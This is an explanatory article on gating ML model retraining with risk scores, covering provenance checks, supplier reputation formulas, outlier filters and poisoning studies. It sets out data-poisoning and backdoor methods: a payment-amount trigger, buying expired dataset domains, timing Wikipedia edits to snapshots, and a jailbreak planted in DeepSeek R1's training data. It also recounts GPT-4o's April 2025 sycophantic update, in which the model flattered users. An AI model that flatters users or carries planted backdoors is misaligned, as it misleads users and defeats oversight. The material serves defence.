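# Gating model retraining on a risk threshold: when to refuse a dataset and how training data is scored for severity

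## What a retraining gate is and what it decides

A retraining gate is a control that determines whether the operator of a deployed machine learning model may update it with a new dataset, called the candidate batch. People or other software depend on the model's output while the decision is pending. The batch may contain tainted data, which are records that may make the model worse or unsafe, whether they come from a mistake or an attacker. The gate gives each batch a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the batch goes into training. Otherwise, the gate holds or refuses it.

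Operators retrain because a model fitted to last year's data gets worse as the world changes. In fraud detection, for example, thieves change their methods once the old ones stop working. Stripe, a payments company, retrains the fraud models it customises for merchants as their products, customers and fraud patterns change. In 2018 it was training and evaluating new fraud models every day, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. The staleness cost is the loss from running an older model while the world changes.

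According to *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, by Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, engineering bugs corrupt some features (the model's input fields, such as the amount of a payment) in almost every new slice of a large production dataset. A gate that refused every imperfect batch would therefore refuse nearly all of them and leave the model in service to go stale, but accepting every batch would sooner or later put a broken model into service. Shankar and colleagues say the difficulty is telling when a batch is corrupted enough to block.

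### One retraining cycle

A hypothetical payments firm retrains its fraud detector every Monday on 10,000 new records. About 2,000 come from the firm's own investigators, 5,000 from a partner bank, and the remaining 3,000 from customers, who report payments they do not recognise or confirm payments the firm has queried.

At the start of the week, the firm gathers these records in one place. Every record then needs a label, "fraud" or "honest", and the labels vary in quality. Some come from an investigator who looked into the payment, some from a bank applying rules the firm cannot see, and some from a customer who pressed a button to dispute the payment. That customer may have forgotten a subscription or may want a refund he is not owed. Next the firm screens the batch for missing fields, impossible values and duplicates. It trains a new version of the detector on the screened batch together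 with older records, and tests that version on payments it kept out of training. If the results are good enough, the firm releases the new version, perhaps to a small share of payments first.

When a release goes badly, the firm rolls back to the previous version, which it must have kept. To find the cause, it also needs to know which data went into the new version. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, lists versioning and rollback among the standard data quality controls.

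Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe data gathering and training as the phases in which an attacker can get in. Because the payments firm retrains every Monday, it is exposed every week rather than just once. How much this matters depends on what the attacker controls. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, point out that a few malicious values need not do harm when feedback comes from many sources, but an attacker who has compromised the feedback channel itself can inject or alter anything.

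Attackers can even exploit retraining itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a proposed attack on detectors that watch industrial control systems for intrusions. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because normal sensor readings drift over time. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors. The retrained detector then treats such signals as normal and misses the real attack later.

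### Where the gate sits and what it can decide

The payments firm could put a gate between screening and training, where it can judge a batch only by who supplied the data and what the data looks like. If it puts the gate between testing and release instead, it can also measure a trial model, a version trained on the candidate batch but not yet used with customers. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an insider's account of Google's work against spam and abuse, recommends two checks at this later point. The first is to run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and compare their outputs. The second is to test the new classifier on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, which it must classify correctly before launch.

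The later position gives more evidence but requires a training run. It can also make a bad test result harder to diagnose, because the cause may be the batch, a change in the code, or both. A firm can have a gate at each point.

In either place, the gate can make one of four decisions. It can admit the whole batch. It can admit only part of it, for example the investigators' and the bank's records but not the customers' reports. It can quarantine the batch, postponing the choice to admit or refuse it until further checks are done. Or it can refuse the batch, which leaves last week's detector in service.

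Partial admission changes what the model learns. If only customers notice a certain kind of fraud, a detector trained without their reports will be weak on that kind. Partial admission can also work record by record. OWASP suggests filtering out records that deviate strongly from the expected pattern and raising an alert for those that deviate moderately, with a separate threshold for each. Quarantine has a different drawback in a weekly cycle, because the next 10,000 records arrive on Monday even if nobody has finished checking the last batch.

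### Kinds of taint

Four kinds of taint matter to a gate, and each could reach the fraud detector.

- Accidental corruption: the partner bank starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars, so every payment in its file looks a hundred times too large.
- Poisoning that lowers general accuracy: an attacker with thousands of accounts reports honest payments as fraud and confirms fraudulent ones as honest.
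- Targeted poisoning: a thief gets records into the batch that lead the detector to pass payments to one particular shop.
- A backdoor: the thief's records teach the detector to pass any payment of exactly $413.27, whoever sends it and wherever it goes.

The last three are deliberate, so they all count as poisoning. NIST calls the general kind "availability" poisoning, Cinà and colleagues call it "indiscriminate", and OWASP calls it "sabotage". OWASP also uses "targeted" for what the others call a backdoor. The chosen amount of $413.27 is a trigger, the feature that switches on the planted behaviour. A backdoor attacker must control something during training and also present the trigger when the model is in use. That second requirement gives a payments firm little protection, because anyone can choose the amount of a payment.

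For a gate, the most important difference between these attacks is how visible the damage is. According to NIST, general poisoning usually shows up in the ordinary performance figures, and in its simplest version, where the attacker only swaps labels, the attacker may need to poison a large share of the training data. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave the model accurate on nearly everything. A test set of normal payments will contain few or no payments of $413.27, so the backdoored detector can pass with its usual scores.

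Accidents and attacks can be hard to tell apart at the time. A sudden rise in the share of records marked "fraud" might be a crime wave, a fault in the bank's software or an attack. Isaac and Reno concede that a check on the mix of labels may not separate natural drift from poisoning, though it can still prompt somebody to investigate. Security guidance tends to set accidents aside, and OWASP places false data that got in by mistake outside the scope of security. A gate has to account for accidents too, because the detector is just as wrong either way. The cause still affects what to expect next, because an attacker may adapt to the gate, unlike a software fault.

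### Documented cases

The best-documented attempts to poison a live system were aimed at Gmail's spam filter. Users can mark a message as "not spam", and the filter learns from those reports. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary in their favour. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers try poisoning, but Bursztein gives no figure for how far, if at all, they moved the filter, so we can learn little from it about how well poisoning works.

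The better-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after it posted racist and otherwise offensive messages. It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from retraining. A case record in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes it to poisoning. According to that record, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a coordinated group used a "repeat after me" function to skew the data with hateful language. But Neowin reported at the time that some of the shocking tweets were Tay repeating text on request, which people then shared without the context. A bot can repeat a sentence on request without learning from it, so the case is weak evidence about retraining.

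Accidents are better documented because the company can inspect its own pipeline. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

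The update had gone through most of the cycle described above. It did well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. There had been no attack, and the ratings were presumably sincere. The small trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably shared the bias of the data it was supposed to check.

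Training data written by a company's own models can also cause accidents. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit spread beyond it, and OpenAI describes a loop in which model outputs containing the word become training examples and make the next model more likely to use it. Many such examples turned up in the training data for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. This habit did little harm, but a worse one could spread the same way, and a gate that accepts in-house data without checking it would miss it.

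### The quantities a gate works with

Taint probability is the estimated chance that a batch is tainted. Severity is how much harm would follow if the operator used a tainted batch, whether the operator expresses it in money or as a grade on a scale. A risk score combines the two or stands in for them. The simplest combination is a product:

risk score = taint probability × severity

Suppose the payments firm puts the chance of taint in this week's batch at 2% and expects to lose $400,000 if it trains on a tainted batch. The score is 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000. A batch with a 40% chance of taint and an expected loss of $20,000 gets the same score. The firm might still want to treat the two differently, since the second looks like a formatting fault that someone could fix the same day, while the first may be a small chance of a backdoor. The right threshold depends on how the loss from training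 on a tainted batch compares with the loss from delaying a clean one.

Taint probability is the less reliable of the two inputs in a case like this. The firm can count how often the bank's files have arrived broken, but an attacker chooses when to attack, so a year without problems is only modest evidence about what will arrive next Monday. Many checks don't estimate the probability at all. They measure how unusual a record is, and the operator uses that figure as the risk score. This is convenient, but it can flag harmless records and miss poisoned ones that look ordinary.

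A check's detection rate is the share of tainted items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Suppose 100 of the week's 10,000 records are tainted, and a check flags 80 of them along with 99 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%. Even so, 99 of the 179 flagged records, or 55%, are clean, because clean records far outnumber tainted ones in the full set.

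Both rates can refer to records or to whole batches, and the two are easily confused. With a 5% false positive rate on records, the gate rejects about 500 good records a week. With the same rate on batches, it stops two or three clean batches a year, and the firm loses all 10,000 records in each, at least until somebody clears them.

### Four views of what a gate should judge

There are four views on how to gate a batch of training data. Some would admit a batch if its provenance, the record of where the data came from and who has handled it, is sound. Others would search the records themselves for errors, outliers and traces of an attack. A third view is that the operator should train a trial model on the batch and measure what changes. The fourth is that the operator should rely little on the gate, accept some doubtful data and concentrate on limiting the damage it can do. OWASP's guide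 lists controls that fit each view, and an operator can combine them, so the disagreement is mostly about which kind of evidence should decide whether a batch is admitted.

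## Judging data by its source

An attacker can choose what poisoned records look like. A thief who wants a fraud detector to pass payments of $413.27 can copy every other field from real payments, and an analyst who does not know the amount has nothing to look for. This is the main reason to judge a batch by its source rather than its contents, and to admit it only if the operator can verify where it came from.

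Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a technique called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned datasets get past filters even when the defender knows exactly what the attack targets. They also describe subliminal learning, in which a language model with some trait writes text unrelated to it, and a second model trained on that text acquires the trait anyway. They know of no technique that detects either. But subliminal learning works only when both models derive from the same base model, so an operator could tell which data to worry about from a record of which model wrote each text, though not from the text itself.

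Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, add that poison detectors are statistical, so they sometimes flag clean data or miss poisoned data. Checking whether a file has changed since its owner approved it gives a definite answer.

### What each control proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single digit of the file changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the partner bank sends the payments firm a hash along with its 5,000 records, the firm can compute the hash itself and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the one the bank hashed, but not that its contents are correct. If the bank's software had already turned dollars into cents, the hash would still match. A match also means little if an intruder could have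 replaced both the file and the hash.

A digital signature deals with that last problem. The bank signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody holding the bank's key approved this exact file, but that person may have been dishonest or mistaken, or may have stolen the key. Stokes and colleagues propose a signed description, or manifest, for every dataset, program and model, and they also record each manifest in a ledger. One reason is that a signature's date may come from the signer's own clock, which an attacker can set wrongly, whereas the ledger preserves the order in which manifests were published.

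A hash of the whole file shows that something changed but not which record. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a way to check individual records, called a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each record together with its label, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Flipping one label changes that final hash, and the training program stops before it loads any data. Checking a single record against the final hash takes about 14 steps for a batch of 10,000.

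A fixed snapshot is a copy of the data that nobody can alter after a certain moment. The firm can be sure it is training on the same data it screened, and it can go back to that copy later. But the snapshot also preserves any poison already in the data. Access control limits who can change the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage and approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset. This makes tampering harder for a single employee, but not for two who cooperate, and it doesn't affect what happened at the bank before the file arrived.

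The last of these controls is a lineage record, a detailed form of provenance that includes who labelled each item and which filters or conversions the firm applied. According to the review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), lineage records are moving from ordinary, editable logs to logs secured by hashes. A lineage record can be accurate even if the batch it describes is bad. Such records are probably most useful after an attack. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes a method for tracing a model's error on an input back to the training data responsible. The lineage record then shows where that data came from.

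*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate built on such evidence. The gate checks signed claims about a dataset or model and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. Missing evidence leads to quarantine. The paper has no experimental results yet and acknowledges that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor.

### How a source earns a score

Once the firm knows which source a batch came from, it has to decide how far to trust that source. One method comes from online marketplaces, where buyers need to judge sellers they have never met. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate a seller's future conduct from counts of good and bad dealings. Applied to data suppliers, their formula becomes:

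expected taint rate = (tainted batches + 1) / (all batches + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, the assumption that every taint rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before any evidence. Suppose the bank has sent 18 clean batches and 1 tainted one. The expected taint rate is 2/21, or about 9.5%. This is higher than the observed share of 1/19, or 5.3%, because the formula accounts for the uncertainty that remains after only 19 batches. The bank's next file would have a risk score of about $38,000, using the $400,000 loss assumed earlier for a tainted batch.

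With so few batches, the choice of prior affects the estimate a good deal. If the firm's experience with similar suppliers suggested a taint rate of 2%, and the firm gave that experience the weight of 50 batches, the estimate would be 2/69, or 2.9%. The firm can't tell from the bank's record alone which prior is right.

A single figure also hides how uncertain the estimate is. With the uniform prior, there is a 5% chance that the bank's true taint rate is above about 22%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) studied a similar problem in software that accepts a model's answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. Thresholds based on a plain estimate failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that required statistical evidence for each threshold failed in none. Data suppliers are a different case, but a gate would probably be safer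 using the 22% than the 9.5%, although it would also stop more clean batches.

The formula also assumes that a source's behaviour never changes, a weakness that ElSalamouny (2009) points out. A bank that replaces its software is in effect a new source. Jøsang and Ismail therefore give old evidence less weight. If each batch counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the timing of the tainted batch matters a lot.

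| Position of the tainted batch among the 19 | Expected taint rate, no discounting | Expected taint rate, 10% discount per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 9.5% | 18.8% |
| Tenth | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| First | 9.5% | 10.8% |

The estimate rises even when the tainted batch is the oldest, because discounting also reduces the weight of the clean batches. At this rate the weights never add up to more than 10, so the estimate for a source with a perfect record can never fall below 1/12, or 8.3%. If a firm discounted by only 2% per batch, the estimate could fall to 1/52, or 1.9%, but it would respond more slowly when a good supplier turned bad.

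These figures include only the tainted data that somebody found. If the bank's file contained a backdoor that nobody noticed, the batch is recorded as clean and improves the bank's score.

### Testing each source's records together

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use provenance to detect poisoned data as well as to identify who sent it. They reason that an attacker can usually control only some of the sources, so poisoned records will cluster by origin. For example, a fraudster can lie to a card company about a transaction but cannot change which account it belongs to.

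The method groups records by a feature the attacker cannot forge, such as the account or the device. For each group, it trains one model with the group's records and one without them, then compares the two on a set of trusted records. If the model does better without the group, the operator discards the whole group. The method thus uses provenance to form the groups and a trial model to test their effect. Grouping helps because a hundred poisoned records from the same device can noticeably change accuracy, even though a single one may hardly affect it. It also reduces the number of training runs, which depends on the number of groups instead of the number of records.

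A second version needs no trusted records. It randomly divides all the data into a training half and an evaluation half, and tests a group by removing that group's records from both. Otherwise, poisoned records left in the evaluation half could distort the test of their own source. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training half alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the source looked harmless. Removing it from both halves raised the accuracy from 82% to 93%.

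Most of the experiments used trusted records. In one, ten honest devices and two dishonest ones supplied 1,000 training records, of which 200 were poisoned. The attack cut accuracy by about 20%. The defence began to help once there were 120 trusted records to test on. With 280, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on clean records. A rival method that tested records without using their origin did poorly throughout.

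The defence did less well in other conditions. With 100 records per device, it stopped helping once the attacker held half of the devices. With 50 records per device and only 10% of the devices dishonest, accuracy was 83.4% with the defence and 85.8% without it, which suggests the defence was discarding data from honest devices. The experiments also made the task easier by having each device send either all poisoned or all clean data. Baracaldo and colleagues considered only attackers who want to lower general accuracy, and they left collusion between sources for later work. A backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so this comparison would probably not detect one.

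The payments firm would also have to choose how to group its records. Grouping by supplier gives three groups, and if the customers' group did badly, the firm would lose all 3,000 reports, most of them honest. Grouping by customer account could give thousands of groups with one or two records each, far too few to affect a model's accuracy.

### Datasets that pointed to other people's websites

Source checks matter most when many parties handle the data, and the large public datasets of the early 2020s were an extreme case. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wanted to train on one had to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers had compiled the list.

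*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the domains listed in web-scale datasets had expired and that anyone could buy them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, or roughly 40,000 pictures. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

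Wikipedia had a different weakness, which was the timing of its official snapshots. Many developers train on these copies of the site, which a program made twice a month, saving articles in a predictable order. An attacker could estimate when the program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the page just beforehand. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot could save it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits to test this, and they expected limits on editing and bans on offenders to keep the real figure lower.

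The maintainers of six of the datasets have since published hashes of the images, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. The option stops the expired-domain attack for anyone who turns it on. But three datasets published after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Two older face datasets already had hashes when the researchers studied them, but nearly all the download programs ignored the hashes.

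Strict hash checking can also discard usable data. Carlini and colleagues compared 3.3 million images from a dataset downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, since resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash, but requiring a match would still have discarded 62% of the images that remained online. Looser hashes that tolerate small edits would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes.

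Poisoning through public web data has also happened in practice at least once. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users bypass the model's safety rules. Hashes would not have prevented this, because the text was malicious before anyone collected it.

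### The joint government guidance of May 2025

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI data security jointly with the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies, and the cybersecurity centres of Britain and New Zealand. The agencies advise operators to use authoritative sources where possible and to log the path data takes through a system. The log should be a signed database where people can add entries but can't change existing ones unnoticed. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision with a signature designed to withstand quantum computers. Operators should check the database's certificate at every training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

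The agencies want the operator to check outside data for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to sign it on arrival. They also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material. This promise is weaker than it sounds, because a supplier who has never checked for poisoned data could honestly make it.

The advice on public datasets closely follows Carlini and colleagues. Curators should publish hashes, downloaders should discard whatever fails to match, and sites such as Wikipedia should randomise the order of their snapshots or hold them back until reviewers have checked recent edits. These measures do not work for data crawled from the open web, which has no trusted original to compare against. For crawled data, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a caption only if it appears with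 the same image on many websites. They advise organisations that cannot do the necessary checking to avoid crawled data for now. The payments firm could apply the same idea by counting a customer's report only when the bank's records agree with it, though it would then lose reports of frauds that only customers notice.

In the same document, the agencies recommend searching the data for anomalies before training, in addition to checking its provenance. They give no figures for how much any of these measures reduces the risk.

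### Trusted sources that fail, and new ones

In guidance for Microsoft engineers, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) give the example of a company that trains its models on futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An intruder who breaks into the site's database can then poison the data at will without the company knowing. The data provider could stop this intruder by signing the data before it reaches the website and keeping the key elsewhere. But signing would not stop an intruder who got into the system where the provider prepares and signs its files, or a dishonest employee there. After a breach, the company could still use lineage records to identify the batches it took while the intruder had access, and a snapshot to restore an earlier copy.

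A patient attacker can earn trust by behaving honestly at first. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales. Similarly, a data supplier could send the payments firm 50 clean weekly batches before sending a poisoned one. With a uniform prior and no discounting, the supplier's expected taint rate would have fallen to 1/52, or 1.9%, just before the poisoned batch.

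Discounting old evidence helps a little here. If evidence lost 10% of its weight with each new batch, the estimate for the same supplier would still be 8.4% after 50 clean batches. If the firm then found poison in the 51st, the estimate would rise to 16.7%, compared with 3.8% without discounting. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to high-value dealings, so that a long run of trivial clean batches adds little trust in an important one. Neither measure helps if the firm never finds the poison. An attacker can also spread it thinly over many batches, and the joint guidance treats gradual changes as more likely to be ordinary drift than an attack.

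With a uniform prior, a new supplier with no record has an expected taint rate of 50%, which gives a risk score of $200,000 at the assumed $400,000 loss. If a firm refused everything with that score, it would never accept the supplier's first batch, and the supplier could never build a record. But if newcomers started at a lower rate, a supplier with a bad record could benefit by coming back under another name. Quarantine is a reasonable compromise, since the firm can check the first few batches by hand and add the results to the supplier's record. An established supplier could also vouch for a new one, and Jøsang and Ismail show how to weight a recommendation by the recommender's reputation. Old data can lack a record too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an audit that found licensing and attribution problems across widely used text collections.

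The payments firm's customers are harder to judge as sources than any supplier. If most of them report a payment only once or twice, nearly every account is a new source, and the firm cannot check 3,000 reports by hand every week. It can verify that a report came from a logged-in account, but this gives it very little evidence about whether the payment was fraudulent.

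## Judging data by its contents

Even when the payments firm knows nothing about the customers who send reports, it can check whether the amount, shop and label in each report fit together, and whether this week's 3,000 reports resemble those of earlier weeks.

Screening is also quick, since a program can compare 10,000 records with a year of older ones in minutes. A batch that fails never reaches training. Dell, the computer maker, has argued to the US patent office that checking a batch first avoids wasting computing time on updating a model with bad data. According to a related Dell patent, *Managing artificial intelligence models to identify goals of malicious attackers* (2025), an operator that finds poisoned data late has to retrain the model and also replace the outputs that customers have already received. The payments firm would have to recheck the payments its bad detector had passed.

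### The simplest gate

Dell made that argument in support of application 18/147,774, filed in December 2022, which describes a very simple gate. Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Preventing Introduction of Poisoned Training Data* (2026) reproduces the claims and the examiner's decision. The gate compares a candidate batch with historical data that the model has already trained on, then computes a score for how likely the batch is to contain poisoned data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the gate treats the batch as poisoned, and the operator can discard it or investigate its source. Otherwise the batch can go into training. The score does not account for severity.

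One version sorts the historical data into clusters of similar records and raises the score when a new value falls inside a cluster, so familiar data counts as suspicious. According to the related patent, this is because an attacker may make poisoned data from old training data, for example by joining part of a photograph of a masked face to part of an unmasked one. The rule would work badly for the payments firm, because most honest payments look like earlier honest payments.

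Dell had no patent on this gate as of April 2026. The examiner issued a final rejection on January 13, finding that the comparison is an abstract idea because a person could do it with pen and paper, and that earlier applications made the gate obvious, including one by Baracaldo and colleagues on using provenance to find poisoned data. Dell can still reply to a final rejection, and it discussed the case with the examiner by telephone on April 9, the latest step on record as of April 19. In March, a different examiner rejected the broadest claims of a similar Dell application but would allow narrower ones containing the cluster rule, according to Prosecution Insights' *Detecting Poisoned Training Data for Artificial Intelligence Models Using Variable Clustering Criteria* (2026).

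Most other content filters work the opposite way and treat unfamiliar data as suspicious.

### Comparing a batch with past data

The firm can start with a single field, such as the payment amount. For each amount, it computes the share of past payments at or below that amount, and the same share for the new batch. The score is the largest gap between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Suppose 60% of the bank's past payments were $50 or less. If the bank's software starts sending cents instead of dollars, perhaps 1% of the new amounts will be 50 or less, and the score will be at least 59 percentage points.

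For 10,000 new records and 500,000 old ones, chance alone would produce a gap above about 1.4 points in one week out of twenty. Weeks also differ because of holidays and paydays, so the firm would need a threshold above 1.4 points. If a thief slips in 50 records of exactly $413.27, those records can move any of these shares by at most 0.5 points, so the comparison will almost certainly miss them.

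The same method works for other fields, and a simpler comparison works for the share of records marked "fraud". But checking one field at a time misses unusual combinations, such as an ordinary amount spent at an ordinary shop where customers don't usually spend that much.

### Flagging odd records

Outlier filters check records one by one. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) compares four such filters on seven small datasets, each with one record in ten poisoned to lower the model's general accuracy.

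The first filter finds the ten records most similar to the one it is checking, and flags that record if more than 60% of the ten share a different label. Two other filters use a small set of trusted records to learn how far records with each label usually lie from their neighbours. One uses distance alone, and the other, the local outlier factor, also accounts for how densely packed the nearby records are. Both flag records that score higher than nearly all the trusted ones.

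Müller and colleagues designed the fourth filter themselves. It trains a small model on the whole batch, including the poisoned records, and computes the probability the model assigns to each record's label. Because most records are clean, the model tends to assign low probabilities to the poisoned labels. The filter sorts the records by this probability, discards those below the steepest rise, and repeats the process.

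Müller and colleagues express errors as shares of the whole dataset, so their figure of about 2% for missed poison is really about a fifth of the poison. Converted to detection and false positive rates, their averages are:

| Filter | Needs trusted records | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels | No | 82% | 3.4% |
| Distance within each label | Yes | 64% | 5.2% |
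| Local outlier factor | Yes | 69% | 4.1% |
| Likelihood of the given label | No | 78% | 1.8% |

The filters did worse than their averages on the spam email dataset, which is probably the closest of the seven to fraud records. The neighbour filter caught 49% of the poison there, the likelihood filter 45% and the distance filter about 3%. Müller and colleagues point out that distance is less useful when records have many fields, because most records are then about equally far apart. Their own filter doesn't rely on distance. It caught no more of the spam poison than the neighbour filter, but it discarded far fewer clean emails.

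Outlier filters can do much better when the poisoned data stands out. In *Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, a study of intrusion detectors, poisoning cut accuracy to 50% in most settings. A filter based on clusters of closely packed records restored accuracy to about its original level.

### Voting among models trained on different periods

All these comparisons are harder if the history contains attacks. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) addresses this problem for detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training data contains an attack, such a detector learns it as normal and misses it later.

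Their method assumes that any one attack appears only in short stretches of the data. They cut the history into slices of a few hours and train a small detector, or micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then labels each packet, a small unit of network data, as normal (0) or abnormal (1). The packet's score is a weighted average of those labels:

score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

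Here L is a micro-model's label for the packet, and w is the micro-model's weight, which is either the same for all micro-models or equal to the number of packets that micro-model trained on. The operator removes every packet that scores above a voting threshold V and trains the final detector on the rest.

Suppose an attack is present in 20 of 100 slices and all the weights are equal. The 20 micro-models trained on those slices have learned the attack as normal, but the other 80 flag it, so the attack's score is 0.8. With V at 0.45, the operator removes it from the training data. If the attack were present in 60 slices, its score would be 0.4 and it would stay.

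Cretu and colleagues tried this on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers. They trained 100 micro-models on 300 hours, cleaned another 100 hours, and used the last 100 hours as a test. Without cleaning, a detector called Anagram found none of the attacks in the test traffic. After cleaning, it found all of them on all three servers, with a false positive rate of 0.10% to 0.34%. A second detector, Payl, found 0% to 64% of attacks without cleaning and 61% to 87% after it. Even a false positive rate of 0.10% means about 770 false alarms on the busiest server, whose test traffic contained only 99 attack packets. The attacks already in the traffic were of just four kinds, all aimed at forum software, though the method also worked on several worms that the researchers added.

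The vote failed when the researchers put one attack into every slice. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. To counter this, they had sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, so a site that had recognised the attack could help one that had learned it as normal. With one server poisoned and the other two clean, this restored detection to 100%. The faster method of combining the models took under half a minute but roughly doubled or tripled the false positive rate. A slower method avoided the increase but took between 11 and 33 minutes. Neither method would help if an attacker poisoned every site at once.

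### The Czech malware study

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (May 2026), Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz tested a content filter on a malware detector that retrains on a feed of new program files. They used 40% of the data to train the detector, 20% as the incoming feed, 20% to train the filter, and 20% for testing.

The attacker takes malicious programs and adds material from harmless ones without changing what the programs do. Some additions go into the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses, and others are whole sections of the file. The attacker cannot see the detector but knows roughly which features it uses, and practises on a substitute model trained on public data. The researchers assumed that the altered programs were labelled "harmless" in the training data. Recall in their results is the share of malware that the retrained detector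 catches.

| Imports added | Sections added | Poison in the training data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | No poison | 0% | 0.947 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 2.85% | 0.860 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 2 | 5.81% | 0.934 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 5.24% | 0.935 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 6.68% | 0.930 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 6.73% | 0.931 | 2.0% |

The lightest alteration, two added imports, did the most damage, although it made up the smallest share of the training data. The drop in recall somewhat overstates the harm because the detector's alarm threshold also rose in that retraining, from 0.597 to 0.794, which is why false alarms fell too. The detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well, scoring 0.9918 compared with 0.9922 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so lowering the threshold would probably recover much of the lost recall. When the altered programs had the correct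 label, "malicious", the detector's performance remained stable, so the damage came from the wrong labels.

The filter combines three models, one based on byte frequencies, one on content such as text and library names, and one on the file's structure. A file enters training only if all three agree. Against the most heavily altered programs, with eight imports and eight sections added, the filter caught 95.6% of the poison and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural model alone caught 94.2% of the poison, so the other two added only 1.4 percentage points. They probably also caused the filter to reject much of the clean data it lost, since both were less accurate than the structural model on ordinary files.

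Dolejš and colleagues give no catch rate for the lightest alteration, which mattered most. They say the structural model detects added imports easily, which is encouraging, but the 95.6% is not evidence that the filter would have prevented the fall in recall to 0.860. They also did not measure the recall of a detector retrained on the filtered feed. They describe the work as preliminary because it used a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

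If 100 of the 10,000 records in the payments firm's weekly batch were tainted, a filter with these rates would catch about 96 of them. It would also flag about 1,530 clean records, so 94% of the flagged records would be clean.

### When the world changes

A filter that compares new data with old data measures change, but legitimate data changes too. The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners treats poisoning and drift as separate risks, but such a filter can score both as equally different from the old data.

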